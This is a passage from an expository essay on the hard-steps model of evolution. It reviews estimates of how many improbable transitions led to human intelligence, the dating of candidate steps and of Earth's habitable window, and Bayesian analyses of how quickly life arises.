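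The hard-steps model has also worked well in medicine. Researchers introduced the same mathematics in 1953 to explain cancer, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. A cell turns cancerous after several mutations, typically six or seven, each of which would take much longer than a lifetime to appear in any given cell. But a person has about 3 × 10^13 cells, so at least one often acquires all the necessary mutations, and about 40 per cent of people develop cancer. The risk rises with age as a power law, as the model predicts, and researchers sometimes use the power to infer the number of mutations. The same inference is much weaker for the evolution of intelligence, because we have data from many patients of every age but from only one planet.

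### How many hard steps there could have been

If humans arrived when 80 per cent of the window had gone, the chance of arriving that early or earlier is 0.8^n. The more hard steps there are, the closer to the deadline intelligence should appear on a successful planet. The last column of the table shows how well each value of *n* predicts an arrival at exactly the 80 per cent mark, relative to one hard step. Its values are proportional to n × 0.8^(n − 1).

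| Hard steps (n) | Average share of the window used | Chance of arriving this early | Fit relative to one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 88% | 21% | 1.8 |
| 12 | 92% | 7% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 95% | 1% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 98% | 0.001% | 0.001 |

Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's calculation that, with seven steps, the chance of having this much time left is 21 per cent, and they take the timing to suggest that there were fewer than eight. A chance of about one in five is too high to support that limit strongly. Four or five steps fit the timing best, but only about twice as well as one, and twelve fit as well as one. The evidence against a higher number of steps becomes strong at around twenty and overwhelming at a hundred, where the chance of having this much time left is about 1 in 5 billion.

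This is still useful because many people picture Hard Intelligence as involving hundreds or thousands of unlikely innovations, each improving the brain a little. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect cannot be hiding that kind of luck. It could hide a few extremely lucky events, and *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) points out that intelligent life could be extremely rare even with only one hard step.

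The model also makes it unlikely that many hard steps happened in a short period. Suppose there were seven and the last was completed when humans arrived. The other six then fell at random over the preceding 4.4 billion years, and the chance that any of them came after the human and chimpanzee lines split, 6 million years ago, is about 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom's claim that there was at most one hard step in that time is therefore well supported. Hanson made the same claim about the last hundred million years, but it is less secure there because the chance of a second step is about 13 per cent. Over the 600 million years since the first neurons, the chance is nearly 60 per cent with seven steps in all and about 36 per cent with four. The timing of human evolution therefore gives little reason to think that all the other hard steps came before brains.

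### From one or two steps to between four and eight

Setting the average arrival time equal to the actual one gives a quick estimate:

n ≈ time used ÷ time left.

In 1983 Carter took the window for intelligence to evolve to be the Sun's whole hydrogen-burning life, about 10 billion years. Humans evolved a little under halfway through it, so the time elapsed and the time left were about equal, which gave an estimate of about one hard step. If 45 per cent of the window had passed, the chance of evolving this early would be 45 per cent with one hard step, 20 per cent with two and 9 per cent with three. Carter settled on one or two.

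The result surprised him. He had expected several tens of hard steps, since the fossil record seemed to show an important advance, such as the placenta, every hundred million years or so. He saw two possible explanations. Earth might become uninhabitable much sooner than the Sun's lifetime suggested, for a climatic reason nobody yet understood. Or most of the apparent milestones might not have been needed for intelligence, since a civilization of egg-laying animals seems perfectly possible. At the time he preferred the second.

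Later climate research supported the first, leaving Earth only about another billion habitable years. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* therefore uses a window of about 6 billion years. Dividing the roughly 5 billion years elapsed by the 1 billion remaining gives five hard steps, and Carter put the likely range at four to eight. He leaned towards six, partly because of which events in the fossil record he thought might have been hard. The evolutionary history was almost the same as before, but the number of steps rose because the estimate of Earth's remaining habitable time had fallen.

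The estimate is very sensitive to the time left because it divides by that number. With 4.4 billion years used, 1.9 billion years remaining would give about two hard steps, and 300 million would give about fifteen.

Other gaps, used in the same way, give equally noisy estimates. Hanson and colleagues start from a window of 5.4 billion years and assume no delays or easy steps. The 1.1 billion years remaining then imply 3.9 hard steps, while the roughly 0.4 billion years between Earth becoming habitable and life appearing imply 12.5. They take at least six as a middle estimate. The two figures are compatible, because with only four hard steps, a first gap of 0.4 billion years or less would still occur about a quarter of the time.

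### Relaxing the assumptions

The derivation above assumed a simple chain of very hard steps, and several people have checked what happens when the assumptions change.

Carter proved that steps of the same difficulty are equally spaced, and Hanson used computer simulations to confirm that the spacing stays almost equal when their difficulty differs. The approximation is worst for steps that are only just hard. For example, the third lock, whose expected time equals the deadline, takes an average of 0.20 hours instead of 0.24.

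The predicted dates are also the same if the steps can happen in any order. For very hard steps, the chance of finishing all of them by time *t* is still proportional to t^n, and only the n! in the formula for *p* changes. Shulman and Bostrom, however, describe the bound on *n* as sharper in this case.

Fixed delays make humans' early arrival less likely under the model. If oxygen had to build up for a billion years before anything else could happen, the window was effectively 4.5 billion years long, and humans appeared 3.4 billion years into it. The chance of completing seven hard steps that early falls from 21 to 14 per cent. Easy steps use up time similarly. If they take *E* years in all, Hanson and colleagues give the average gap between hard steps as (T − E)/(n + 1).

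A long run of easy steps behaves much like a delay, as Hanson notes in *Life Without Hard Steps?*. A hundred steps averaging 10 million years each would take about a billion years, give or take only 100 million. In principle, enough easy steps could fill the whole 4.4 billion years and leave no hard steps. The expected time would then be close to the length of the window, a coincidence Carter dismissed at the start because of the broad prior. The formulas add no further reason to dismiss it.

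Some transitions may count as more than one hard step. Hanson and colleagues imagine a species that needs the right eye, hand and stomach all at once, and they assume that the range of designs available for each organ grows steadily with time. The chance of getting all three together then grows as the cube of the time, so this single event affects the dates in the same way as three hard steps. An estimate of six hard steps could therefore describe two or three complicated events.

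Critics have also objected that the model assumes one path to intelligence, when there may have been many. The statistician David Aldous argues mathematically in *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012) that this objection fails, though he calls the wider theory highly speculative. As Hanson describes the result in *New Hard Steps Results*, the hard steps on the path actually taken still have similar average durations when evolution can follow any branching tree of possible paths. At each fork, the first of several competing processes to succeed decides the direction, and every branch can have its own difficulty.

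The reason is easiest to see when every path has the same number of hard steps. If there are a thousand paths to intelligence with four hard steps each, the total chance of success is a sum of a thousand terms, all proportional to T^4. The sum may be a thousand times larger than the chance for one path, but it is still proportional to T^4, so the distribution of dates at which intelligence appears on successful planets is the same.

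### Fast dead ends

Hanson separates steps that evolution can keep attempting from steps that must succeed within a short time or fail forever, such as forming the right kind of solar system. Such a barrier multiplies *p* by some number, perhaps a tiny one, but it doesn't change the dates either, because planets that fail it never produce observers and planets that pass it develop as they would have without it.

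Shulman and Bostrom describe how this could happen in the evolution of the brain. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on almost every planet with animals, and the first design to appear fills all the available niches and shuts out any other. Suppose also that only one design in a million can be built up into a human-level brain. Then on all but one in a million of these planets, animals can never become much cleverer. On the remaining planet, nervous systems appear just as quickly and everything afterwards happens on the usual schedule. Even if its inhabitants dated every fossil perfectly, they would find no sign that their kind of nervous system was so unlikely.

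The problem arises only if nervous systems evolve quickly. If they were a hard step, few planets would evolve any nervous system in time, so the wrong designs would seldom evolve first. The need for a good design would lengthen the expected waiting time of that step, which would count towards *n* like any other hard step.

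## Choosing the candidate steps and the habitable window

To apply the hard-steps model to Earth, a researcher needs dates for the start and end of the habitable window and a dated list of transitions that might have been hard. The window alone gives a rough estimate of *n*, the number of hard steps. With the list, the researcher can also check whether the history of life fits the model and ask how improbable each transition was.

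### The published lists

In 1983 Carter suggested only two candidate steps, the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain. In 2007, in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, he proposed six, taking the middle four from the palaeontologist William Schopf. Watson, in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, argued for fewer than ten steps, with four as the best guess.

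| Candidate step | Carter | Watson | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Mills and colleagues | Approximate date (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before 4.2 on a recent estimate; at least 3.5 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | Yes | No | No | Yes | 3.5 to 2.8 |
| Complex cells | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.0 to 1.7 |
| Sexual reproduction | Yes | No | Yes | No | Before 1.2, probably before 1.7 |
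| Animals, or complex multicellular life | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.6 |
| Human intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less than 0.001 |

Mills and colleagues chose their five candidate steps by how often each appeared in eight published lists. All eight included the origin of life and *Homo sapiens*, six included complex cells, five included photosynthesis and four included animals. The longest list, published by the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler in 1986, had ten steps.

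Barrow and Tipler also proposed a test for hard steps that most later writers have used in some form. A hard step must have happened only once in the history of life and must have been necessary for an intelligent species to exist. They added that the trait involved should depend on many genes. Such a trait is unlikely to vanish from a lineage without a trace, so if it appears to have evolved only once, it probably did. Eyes fail the test because they evolved perhaps 40 times.

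Researchers can disagree about which steps pass the test. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave out multicellular life because it arose more than 40 times. Mills and colleagues include animals because only animals combine complex bodies with cells that can swallow other cells, although they doubt that this or any other candidate was a hard step. It is even harder to judge from one planet whether a step is necessary for intelligence. Barrow and Tipler counted the internal skeleton, which humans certainly needed, but nobody knows whether every intelligent species would need one.

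Some researchers take their candidate steps from the "major transitions in evolution", a list that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described in 1995 for another purpose. Their transitions were changes in how living things store and pass on information. Biologists now usually define a major transition as the formation of a new kind of individual from formerly independent ones. Mills and colleagues call it a category error to use these transitions as a list of hard steps, because a transition can qualify without having anything to do with human origins, as with the colonies of the Portuguese man o' war.

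### Choosing steps by their spacing

Hanson and Watson added the criterion that hard steps should be spread roughly evenly through the history of life. This makes it easy to argue in a circle. If a researcher drops candidates because they fall too close together, the even spacing of the rest is no evidence for the model.

Carter's 2007 paper derives six hard steps from the four eons into which geologists divide Earth's history. One step per eon would fit the model poorly, because the model predicts roughly equal gaps between steps and two of the eons are about twice as long as the others. Carter therefore assigned two steps to each long eon and one to each short eon. He had independent reasons for thinking these six transitions important, but the same method could make almost any uneven history look regular.

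Mills and colleagues examined five steps separated by gaps that average 0.84 billion years, with the longest only two or three times the shortest. They accept that this regularity makes the hard-steps model look more plausible. But if five hard steps fell at random, the four gaps between them would be this even on only about 3 to 10 per cent of successful planets. The spacing is therefore more regular than we would expect under the model, which could be due to chance or to how people chose the steps. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the steps before looking at their dates.

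### How firm the dates are

The earliest dates are the least certain. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* dates this ancestor to 4.2 billion years ago using five pairs of genes, each produced by a duplication before the ancestor lived. Each later split between species therefore appears twice in the family tree of the genes, once for each copy, so a fossil that dates the split can be used twice. The range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion years comes from one model of how the rate of genetic change varies, and a second model gives 4.18 to 4.33 billion.

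This ancestor probably had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria, so life must have begun before it. Some previous studies ruled out such an early date for the ancestor because they assumed that heavy asteroid bombardment sterilized Earth until about 3.8 billion years ago. The 2024 paper rejects that limit because the evidence for the bombardment comes from craters on the Moon, and researchers now question whether it was so intense or even happened.

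Molecular clocks can be badly wrong this far back in time. *An estimate of the deepest branches of the tree of life* (2022) describes an analysis that gave an age of 3.6 to 4.2 billion years when it used 381 genes. When it used only genes for the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery, it gave about 7 billion years, which is more than the age of Earth.

The early date matters because a hard step should seldom happen quickly. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* estimates that life appeared 36 to 800 million years after Earth became habitable. If it took 200 million years, and there were five hard steps and a billion habitable years left, the first step would happen that early on about 17 per cent of successful planets. With two hard steps and 1.86 billion years left, it would do so on about 6 per cent. An early origin of life is therefore compatible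 with its having been a hard step, but would be more surprising if the window is long.

Photosynthesis is also hard to date. According to Westall, some molecular clocks date oxygen-releasing photosynthesis to 3.5 to 3.2 billion years ago, while most of the geological evidence points to 3.2 to 2.8 billion. Oxygen did not build up permanently in the air until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and someone who accepts only this buildup as evidence will date the step much later.

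For complex cells, it is hard to decide which event to date. Kay and colleagues dated duplications in 135 gene families and estimated that complex cells began to evolve between 3.05 and 2.79 billion years ago, and that the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes lived between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago. The host cell already had a nucleus and an elaborate internal skeleton when it acquired the ancestors of mitochondria, around 2.2 billion years ago.

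Speijer (2026) disputes this sequence in *Eukaryogenesis*, arguing that the arrival of the bacterial partner would have exposed the host's genes to damaging forms of oxygen and made them mutate faster. This could make a molecular clock overestimate how much time had passed. If so, the partnership may have come near the start of the process, and the whole process may have been much shorter.

The hard-steps model treats a step as a sudden event after a long wait, which poorly describes a process that took a billion years. Such a process could also have been several hard steps or a series of easy ones. The gap between complex cells and animals is about 1.6 billion years counting from the acquisition of mitochondria, about 1.1 billion counting from the last common ancestor of eukaryotes, and less than half a billion counting from the oldest fossils that clearly belong to living eukaryotic groups,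 which Mills and colleagues date to 1.06 to 1.03 billion years ago.

Sex may not be a separate step. Carter dated it to 1.2 billion years ago, the age of the red algae that provide the first firm fossil evidence of it. But the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes already reproduced sexually, so Mills and colleagues treat sex as part of the origin of complex cells. Removing it leaves a gap of more than a billion years in the middle of Carter's evenly spaced sequence.

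### What will end the habitable window

The Sun will become a red giant in about 5 billion years, but Earth will probably be uninhabitable long before then. As hydrogen fuses in the Sun's core, the core grows denser and fusion speeds up. The Sun will be about 9 per cent brighter in a billion years and 20 per cent brighter in two billion.

The weathering of rocks partly offsets warming on Earth. Rainwater containing carbon dioxide reacts with rocks, and the carbon eventually ends up on the sea floor. Weathering generally speeds up in a warmer climate, removing more carbon dioxide from the air and weakening the greenhouse effect. But plants need carbon dioxide, and on the traditional estimate most stop growing when it falls to about 150 parts per million. Maize, sugar cane and other plants with a more efficient form of photosynthesis can survive down to about 10.

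In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield used the higher limit and estimated that the biosphere would last only another 100 million years. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting used the lower one in 1992 and got 900 million years, the source of the usual figure of about a billion.

*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* challenges this figure. Recent data suggest that weathering responds only weakly to temperature. As plants decline, their roots release less carbon dioxide into the soil, which slows weathering further. In the paper's main simulation, carbon dioxide in the air stops falling after about 1.1 billion years and then rises for a time. Plants die from heat rather than a lack of carbon dioxide, 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now.

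The later date assumes that land plants can tolerate 65°C. The evidence is a grass that grows in geothermally heated soil and can survive repeated exposure to that temperature, but only when its roots carry a fungus infected with a particular virus. Under the traditional limit of 50°C, plants would die out a few hundred million years sooner.

In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) reached similar dates with a three-dimensional climate model. They found that the simpler models behind most earlier estimates overestimate how much a brighter Sun would warm Earth. In one extreme case, weathering would remove enough carbon dioxide to hold the temperature steady, and the level would fall to 10 parts per million in 1.35 billion years and 1 part per million in 1.84 billion. Cacti and some water plants might survive until the later date. In the other extreme case,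 carbon dioxide would stay at today's level, and the average temperature would reach 50°C in 1.68 billion years and 65°C in 1.87 billion.

Earth could lose its oceans first. In a hot enough climate, water vapour rises high into the atmosphere, where sunlight splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space. Evaporation can also run away, because water vapour traps heat and the heat evaporates more water. This runaway starts 1.1 billion years from now in one three-dimensional model and about 2.2 billion years from now in another.

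The newer figures are therefore better treated as upper estimates than as replacements for the usual one. They also estimate how long plants will survive, whereas the hard-steps model requires the last date at which observers could evolve. That date could be much earlier, since few large animals could live in a climate that only the toughest plants survive. Mills and colleagues describe a general prediction that falling oxygen and rising heat will eliminate the major groups of organisms in reverse order of appearance, starting with humans. Technology might keep Earth habitable for longer, but only after observers capable of building it had evolved.

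### How much the answer depends on the window

The third column below gives the estimate of *n* found by setting *n*/(*n* + 1) equal to the share of the window already used. All the rows assume that 4.5 billion years have passed. The last column gives the largest number of hard steps for which a successful planet would have at least a 5 per cent chance of producing observers this early.

| Time left (billion years) | Reason for the figure | Estimated n | Largest n not ruled out at 5% |
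|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | The usual estimate | 4.5 | 14 |
| 1.35 | Strong weathering, with the traditional carbon dioxide limit | 3.3 | 11 |
| 1.8 | Newer estimates for the hardiest plants | 2.5 | 8 |
| 5.0 | The rest of the Sun's hydrogen-burning life | 0.9 | 4 |

Changing the time left from 1.0 to 1.8 billion years nearly halves the estimate. The opening date matters less. With a billion years left, the estimate falls only from 4.5 to 3.9 if the window opened 3.9 billion years ago, at the late end of the range Mills and colleagues give.

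*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* concludes from its longest estimate that two or three hard steps may be a better figure than four or five. This is a reasonable revision of the best guess, but the evidence for it is weak. With 1.8 billion years left, three steps make the date of human arrival most likely, and five make it 85 per cent as likely as three do. A single hard step is also compatible with every row, since the chance that it would happen at least as late as humans arrived is 18 per cent with 1.0 billion years left and 29 per cent with 1.8 billion.

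The opening date would matter much more if the window opened when the air first held enough oxygen for large animals, within about the last billion years. The time intelligence took to evolve and the habitable time left would then be roughly equal, which implies about one hard step. Carter rejected this possibility in 2007 because living things produced the oxygen, and its rise was probably a result of one of the hard steps. On that view, the wait for oxygen was part of the evolutionary process, so the window should open with the first oceans.

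## Estimating the rates of the transitions from their dates

A researcher who accepts the hard-steps model can estimate *n* and still know almost nothing about *p*, because the predicted dates don't depend on the steps' expected waiting times. Another approach doesn't assume that any step was hard. It treats each transition's expected waiting time as unknown and uses the dates to infer which values are plausible. Most of this work is about the origin of life, which seems to have happened soon after Earth became habitable.

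### The early origin of life

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common…?*, compared the origin of life to a daily lottery. Someone who wins within three days is probably not playing a lottery with odds of a million to one. But planets without life contain nobody to ask, so the right comparison is with a gambler picked from a group who have all won within, say, twelve days. Learning that this gambler had won by the third day is still evidence of good odds, though it is weaker. If *q* is the chance of winning on any one day, the likelihood of a win within *n* days, for someone from the group who won within *N* days, is

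[1 − (1 − q)^n] / [1 − (1 − q)^N].

For Earth, a "day" is the longest time life could have taken to appear, which Lineweaver and Davis put at about 600 million years. They assumed that life could have taken up to twice as long and still have led to observers, so *n* (which here counts days, not hard steps) is 1 and *N* is 2. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that life arises on more than 13 per cent of Earth-like planets older than about a billion years.

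Most of that confidence comes from the prior, which gave equal weight to every value of *q* from 0 to 1. With *n* = 1 and *N* = 2, the likelihood simplifies to 1/(2 − q), which is only twice as large at *q* = 1 as at *q* = 0. Before seeing any date, someone with this prior would be 95 per cent sure that life arises on more than about 10 per cent of such planets. The early date raises that threshold from 10 per cent to 13 per cent.

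Lineweaver and Davis considered their result compatible with Carter's argument, since many planets might have life even if very few have intelligent life.

The physicist Flambaum objected in a *Comment* on the paper that we should also expect early life if about ten crucial steps had to follow it, even if the first step was arbitrarily improbable. Lineweaver and Davis answered in *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis* that observers need life to have begun long ago, but not to have begun quickly. If life had started later, observers would have evolved later and measured an older Earth. That is correct as long as the planet stays habitable. Earth has about a billion years of habitability left, so if everything after the origin of life had taken as long as it did, life could have started at most about a billion years later.

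### How conditioning flattens the likelihood

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, made the prior explicit and included the time that observers need after life begins. In their model, life has a constant chance of arising per unit of time once a planet becomes habitable. Suppose it did arise within a time *a*, and had to arise within a longer time *b* for anyone to be here now. With an expected waiting time of τ, the likelihood is

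(1 − e^(−a/τ)) / (1 − e^(−b/τ)).

The top line is the chance of life arising as early as it did. The bottom line conditions on success by counting only planets where life arose early enough for observers to evolve.

In one of their cases, *a* is 200 million years and *b* is 3 billion. The table gives the formula's results for five possible waiting times.

| Expected waiting time | Chance of life within 200 million years | Chance of life within 3 billion years | Likelihood after conditioning |
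|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 1 billion years | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 10 billion years | 0.020 | 0.26 | 0.076 |
| 1 trillion years | 0.0002 | 0.003 | 0.067 |
| 1 million trillion years | 2 × 10^-10 | 3 × 10^-9 | 0.067 |

The early date favours a wait of 100 million years over a wait of a trillion years by about 4,300 to 1 without conditioning, but by only 13 to 1 with it. Making the slow process another million times slower raises the unconditioned odds to about 4.3 billion to 1 but leaves the conditioned odds at 13 to 1. On planets where a very slow process succeeds in time, it is about equally likely to do so at any point in the 3 billion years, so one in fifteen of these planets has life within the first 200 million years, however slow the process is.

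The early date can therefore favour fast life over slow life by a factor of at most about *b*/*a*, which is 15 here. Spiegel and Turner tried several sets of dates and found limits between 1.1 and 300. The limit of 300 requires life to have appeared within 10 million years of Earth becoming habitable, for which they knew of no direct evidence. The limit of 1.1 comes from cases in which life took up to 800 million years to appear and had to do so within 900 million.

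Because the likelihood is flat for long waits, the weight they get depends on the prior. Spiegel and Turner tried three priors. One was uniform over the rate at which life arises and implied that life arises easily. Another was uniform over the waiting time and implied the opposite. In both cases, taking the date into account barely changed the conclusion. Spiegel and Turner also pointed out that the prior used by Lineweaver and Davis behaves like the uniform-rate prior when the chance of life is small.

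Spiegel and Turner preferred a log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude the same weight. With a prior running from a million years to a trillion, the chance that the expected wait for life was over a billion years fell from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent once they took account of how early life began. The result depends heavily on the endpoints. They also considered expected waits of up to 10^22 billion years, which would mean roughly one origin of life in the observable universe. With that upper limit, the chance of an expected wait over a billion years starts at 88 per cent and falls only to a little under 40 per cent. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) had reached a similar conclusion, that life could be confined to Earth and its early start would have required only moderate luck.

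Finding even older fossils might not help much. *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective* (Chen and Kipping, 2018) found that moving the first evidence of life further back adds almost no information once the time life took is much shorter than the shortest expected wait that the prior allows. We would learn far more from a second, independent origin of life, because observers could exist on Earth without it. Suppose life had 500 million years to begin on Mars. If the expected wait were 100 million years, it would almost certainly have begun there, but if the wait were a trillion years, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000. The chance keeps falling as the expected wait grows, so a second origin would help us distinguish even between very long waits.

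### Kipping's odds

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long observers take to evolve once life exists and tried values between 1 and 3.1 billion years. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) instead estimated that time jointly with the waiting time for life. Kipping's model has two stages, life and then intelligence, and both must finish within the habitable window.

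Kipping wanted results that people with very different priors could accept, so he compared the extreme cases, in which life and intelligence each arise either very fast or very slowly. Intelligence took billions of years to evolve on Earth, which rules out the cases where it arises very fast. In the two remaining cases, intelligence arises very slowly, and life arises either very fast or very slowly.

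The comparison takes only a few lines. If life is immediate and intelligence is very slow, intelligence is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the window *T*, so the probability density at the date of its actual arrival is 1/*T*. If both stages are very slow, the possible pairs of dates are spread evenly over a triangle of area *T*²/2, as in the derivation of the hard-steps model, with a density of 2/*T*². Life could have begun at any time before its first trace, which appears a time *t* after the window opens, so the likelihood is 2*t*/*T*². The odds in favour of fast life are therefore

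(1/T) ÷ (2t/T²) = T/(2t).

With a window of 5.3 billion years, the odds that life starts quickly are 2.8 to 1 if the first trace of life is microfossils from 3.465 billion years ago. They rise to 8.7 to 1 if one accepts disputed carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago. Kipping showed that these odds are minimum values within the model, because assuming that intelligence evolves faster only raises them.

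*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping 2025) updated the calculation with an estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things dates from 4.2 billion years ago. The odds rose to 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. A longer habitable future of 1.8 billion years raises them to 15 to 1. They stay at 10 to 1 or above for any length of habitable window, even if some unknown civilization existed as early as 535 million years ago, at the start of the Cambrian. If life began on Mars and travelled to Earth, the odds could be as low as 9 to 1. The uncertainty in the ancestor's date matters about as much as any of these changes, giving a 68 per cent range from roughly 10 to 1 up to 18 to 1.

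Kipping cautions that the ancestor's date may not survive scrutiny and that conditions like Earth's could be very rare even if life starts quickly wherever they occur. The minimum also holds only if intelligence is a single slow step. In a version of Flambaum's objection, if several hard steps had to follow the origin of life, they would take up most of the time before humans arrived, and an early start would be less surprising even if the origin of life was hard. With four hard steps after life instead of one, the same dates give odds of about 5.6 to 1, which is back below the conventional threshold.

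The odds also rest on the assumption that fast and slow life start out equally plausible. Someone who initially thought slow life a thousand times more likely would still favour it by about 77 to 1 after seeing the evidence.

We can infer much less about intelligence from the dates. In the 2020 analysis, the likelihood of a very long waiting time for intelligence is only about one and a half times the average over all possible waiting times. Kipping describes this as 3 to 2 betting odds that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun. The average depends on a prior. Kipping used the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone with no information, and applied it to the fraction of reruns in which a transition succeeds. It favours fractions near 0 and near 1, but it gives only about a 1 in 1,600 chance that the fraction is below one in a million. Carter's argument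 needs a prior that gives substantial probability to far smaller fractions. The 2025 paper does not estimate how hard intelligence was to evolve.

### Whether the selection effect applies

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire, 2025) presents a separate challenge that does not use the early date. It argues that the mere existence of life on Earth is evidence that life starts easily. The argument draws on the problem of old evidence in philosophy. After a coin has landed heads three times, the result is certain, but we still calculate its likelihood as it stood before the tosses, which depends on whether the coin is fair. Whitmire proposes doing the same for Earth before life began. Life was then almost certain to arise if it starts easily, and had a chance below one in ten if it does not. With equal priors, the probability that life starts easily is above 0.91.

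Carter gives life on Earth a likelihood of 1 because nobody could have been here to observe its absence. His argument depends on this feature, and the coin example lacks it, because someone would have seen the coin land tails. Whitmire's other main example is closer to Carter's case. If your parents had an 85 per cent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 per cent chance with it, and you began with even odds on whether they used it, your existence makes it 99 per cent likely that they didn't. This example resembles Neal's case of the sailor's child, and it treats your birth as something that might not have happened. People who reason by SIA will accept the step from this example to the origin of life, but the example gives people who reason by SSA no new reason to change their minds.

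Writers in 2026 still disagree about what life's early start shows. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) uses Whitmire's argument to set a minimum for the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) accepts the selection effect and argues that an early start does not, in general, show that the origin of life is chemically easy. Brewer and colleagues also conclude that the early date is compatible with life being extremely rare.

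### A distribution for every step

The origin of life is only the first transition, and the later dates carry information too. Watson extended Carter's model by working out how the date of each hard step should vary between successful planets. For step *m* out of *n*, the probability density at time *t* is

n! / [(m − 1)! × (n − m)!] × t^(m − 1) × (T − t)^(n − m) / T^n.

The power of *t* comes from the *m* − 1 earlier steps, which have to happen before *t*, and the power of *T* − *t* comes from the later steps, which have to happen between *t* and *T*.

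These curves show how surprising each date is. McCabe and Lucas (2011), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Life in the Galaxy*, used them to assess seven of the major transitions, with a window that opened 4 billion years ago and closes a billion years from now. The first three transitions, which lead up to bacteria, had all happened within about half a billion years. If there were seven hard steps, the third would happen that early on only 3 per cent of successful planets. McCabe and Lucas then merged the first three into a single step, the origin of life. For the resulting five steps, the chances of each happening as early as it did were 41, 70, 50, 27 and 33 per cent.

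They judged a model by how close these percentages came to 50, and so preferred five steps to seven. But if a model is true, the percentages should fall anywhere between 0 and 100, with an average distance from 50 of about 25 points. The average distance is 14 points for the five-step model and 32 for the seven-step model. A model therefore scores best on this measure when the history is more regular than the model predicts. The best evidence against seven steps is the single figure of 3 per cent, which would no longer count against the model if the earliest steps took place elsewhere before life reached Earth. McCabe and Lucas found that this explanation would require life to have begun around 6 billion years ago, before the Solar System existed.

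Watson's curves do not include the waiting times, so they cannot show how hard any step was. *Hello?* (West 2008) reports that Watson put the chance of each step at no more than 10 per cent, which gives less than 0.01 per cent for all four. If the four steps must also happen in order within the same window, the chance falls to roughly 1 in 200,000. The 10 per cent limit comes close to restating the assumption that each step was hard.

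### Fitting all the waiting times together

The most ambitious analysis is by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who fixed the number of transitions and estimated the expected time for each. Their full version has four transitions, from the origin of life to human intelligence, which occur in sequence as in Carter's model.

They started with a log-uniform prior for each expected waiting time, with a lower bound of about five minutes, based on how fast bacteria can divide, and a stated upper bound of 10^10 billion years. They justified such long waits by arguing that a transition might need a particular set of accidents to coincide, each with two equally likely outcomes. Each extra accident would halve the transition's rate, so 33 of them would make the wait almost ten billion times longer.

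Next they used the gaps between the dates, which were 4.2 billion years ago for the start of the window, 3.8 for life, 1.8 for complex cells, 1.2 for sex and the present for intelligence. For any combination of four waiting times, the model gives a probability density for those gaps. They divided this density by the chance that all four transitions would finish before Earth became uninhabitable, as Spiegel and Turner had done for life alone. Multiplying the result by the prior gives the posterior, which is the weight assigned to each combination once the dates are known. Finally, they calculated the success probability *p* for each combination and added up the weight of the combinations with *p* above various thresholds.

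The table shows how much weight lies above three values of *p*, before and after taking account of the dates.

| Transitions included | p above 1 in 100 | p above 1 in 10^12 | p above 1 in 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42%, falling to 2.6% | 66%, falling to 25% | 94%, falling to 68% |
| Life, complex cells and intelligence | 27%, falling to 0.2% | 51%, falling to 6% | 84%, falling to 30% |
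| Life, complex cells, sex and intelligence | 18%, falling to 0.03% | 39%, falling to 1.4% | 71%, falling to 11% |

When all four transitions are included, nearly nine tenths of the weight is on success being rarer than 1 in 10^24, which would probably leave us alone in the observable universe. Part of this pessimism doesn't depend on the dates, since each added transition is another chance to fail. If sex arose as part of the origin of complex cells, the second row applies.

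Like the single date in Carter's argument, these dates are strong evidence against short waits but barely distinguish between long ones. For each transition, the posterior peaks near the time it actually took, then stays nearly flat on a logarithmic scale up to the prior's upper bound. The median therefore depends mainly on where the researcher sets that bound, which is why the paper gives no single best estimate of a waiting time. With an upper bound of 10^10 billion years, the median wait for each transition is around 10^5 billion years. With a bound of 10^20 billion years, it would be around 10^10 billion years.

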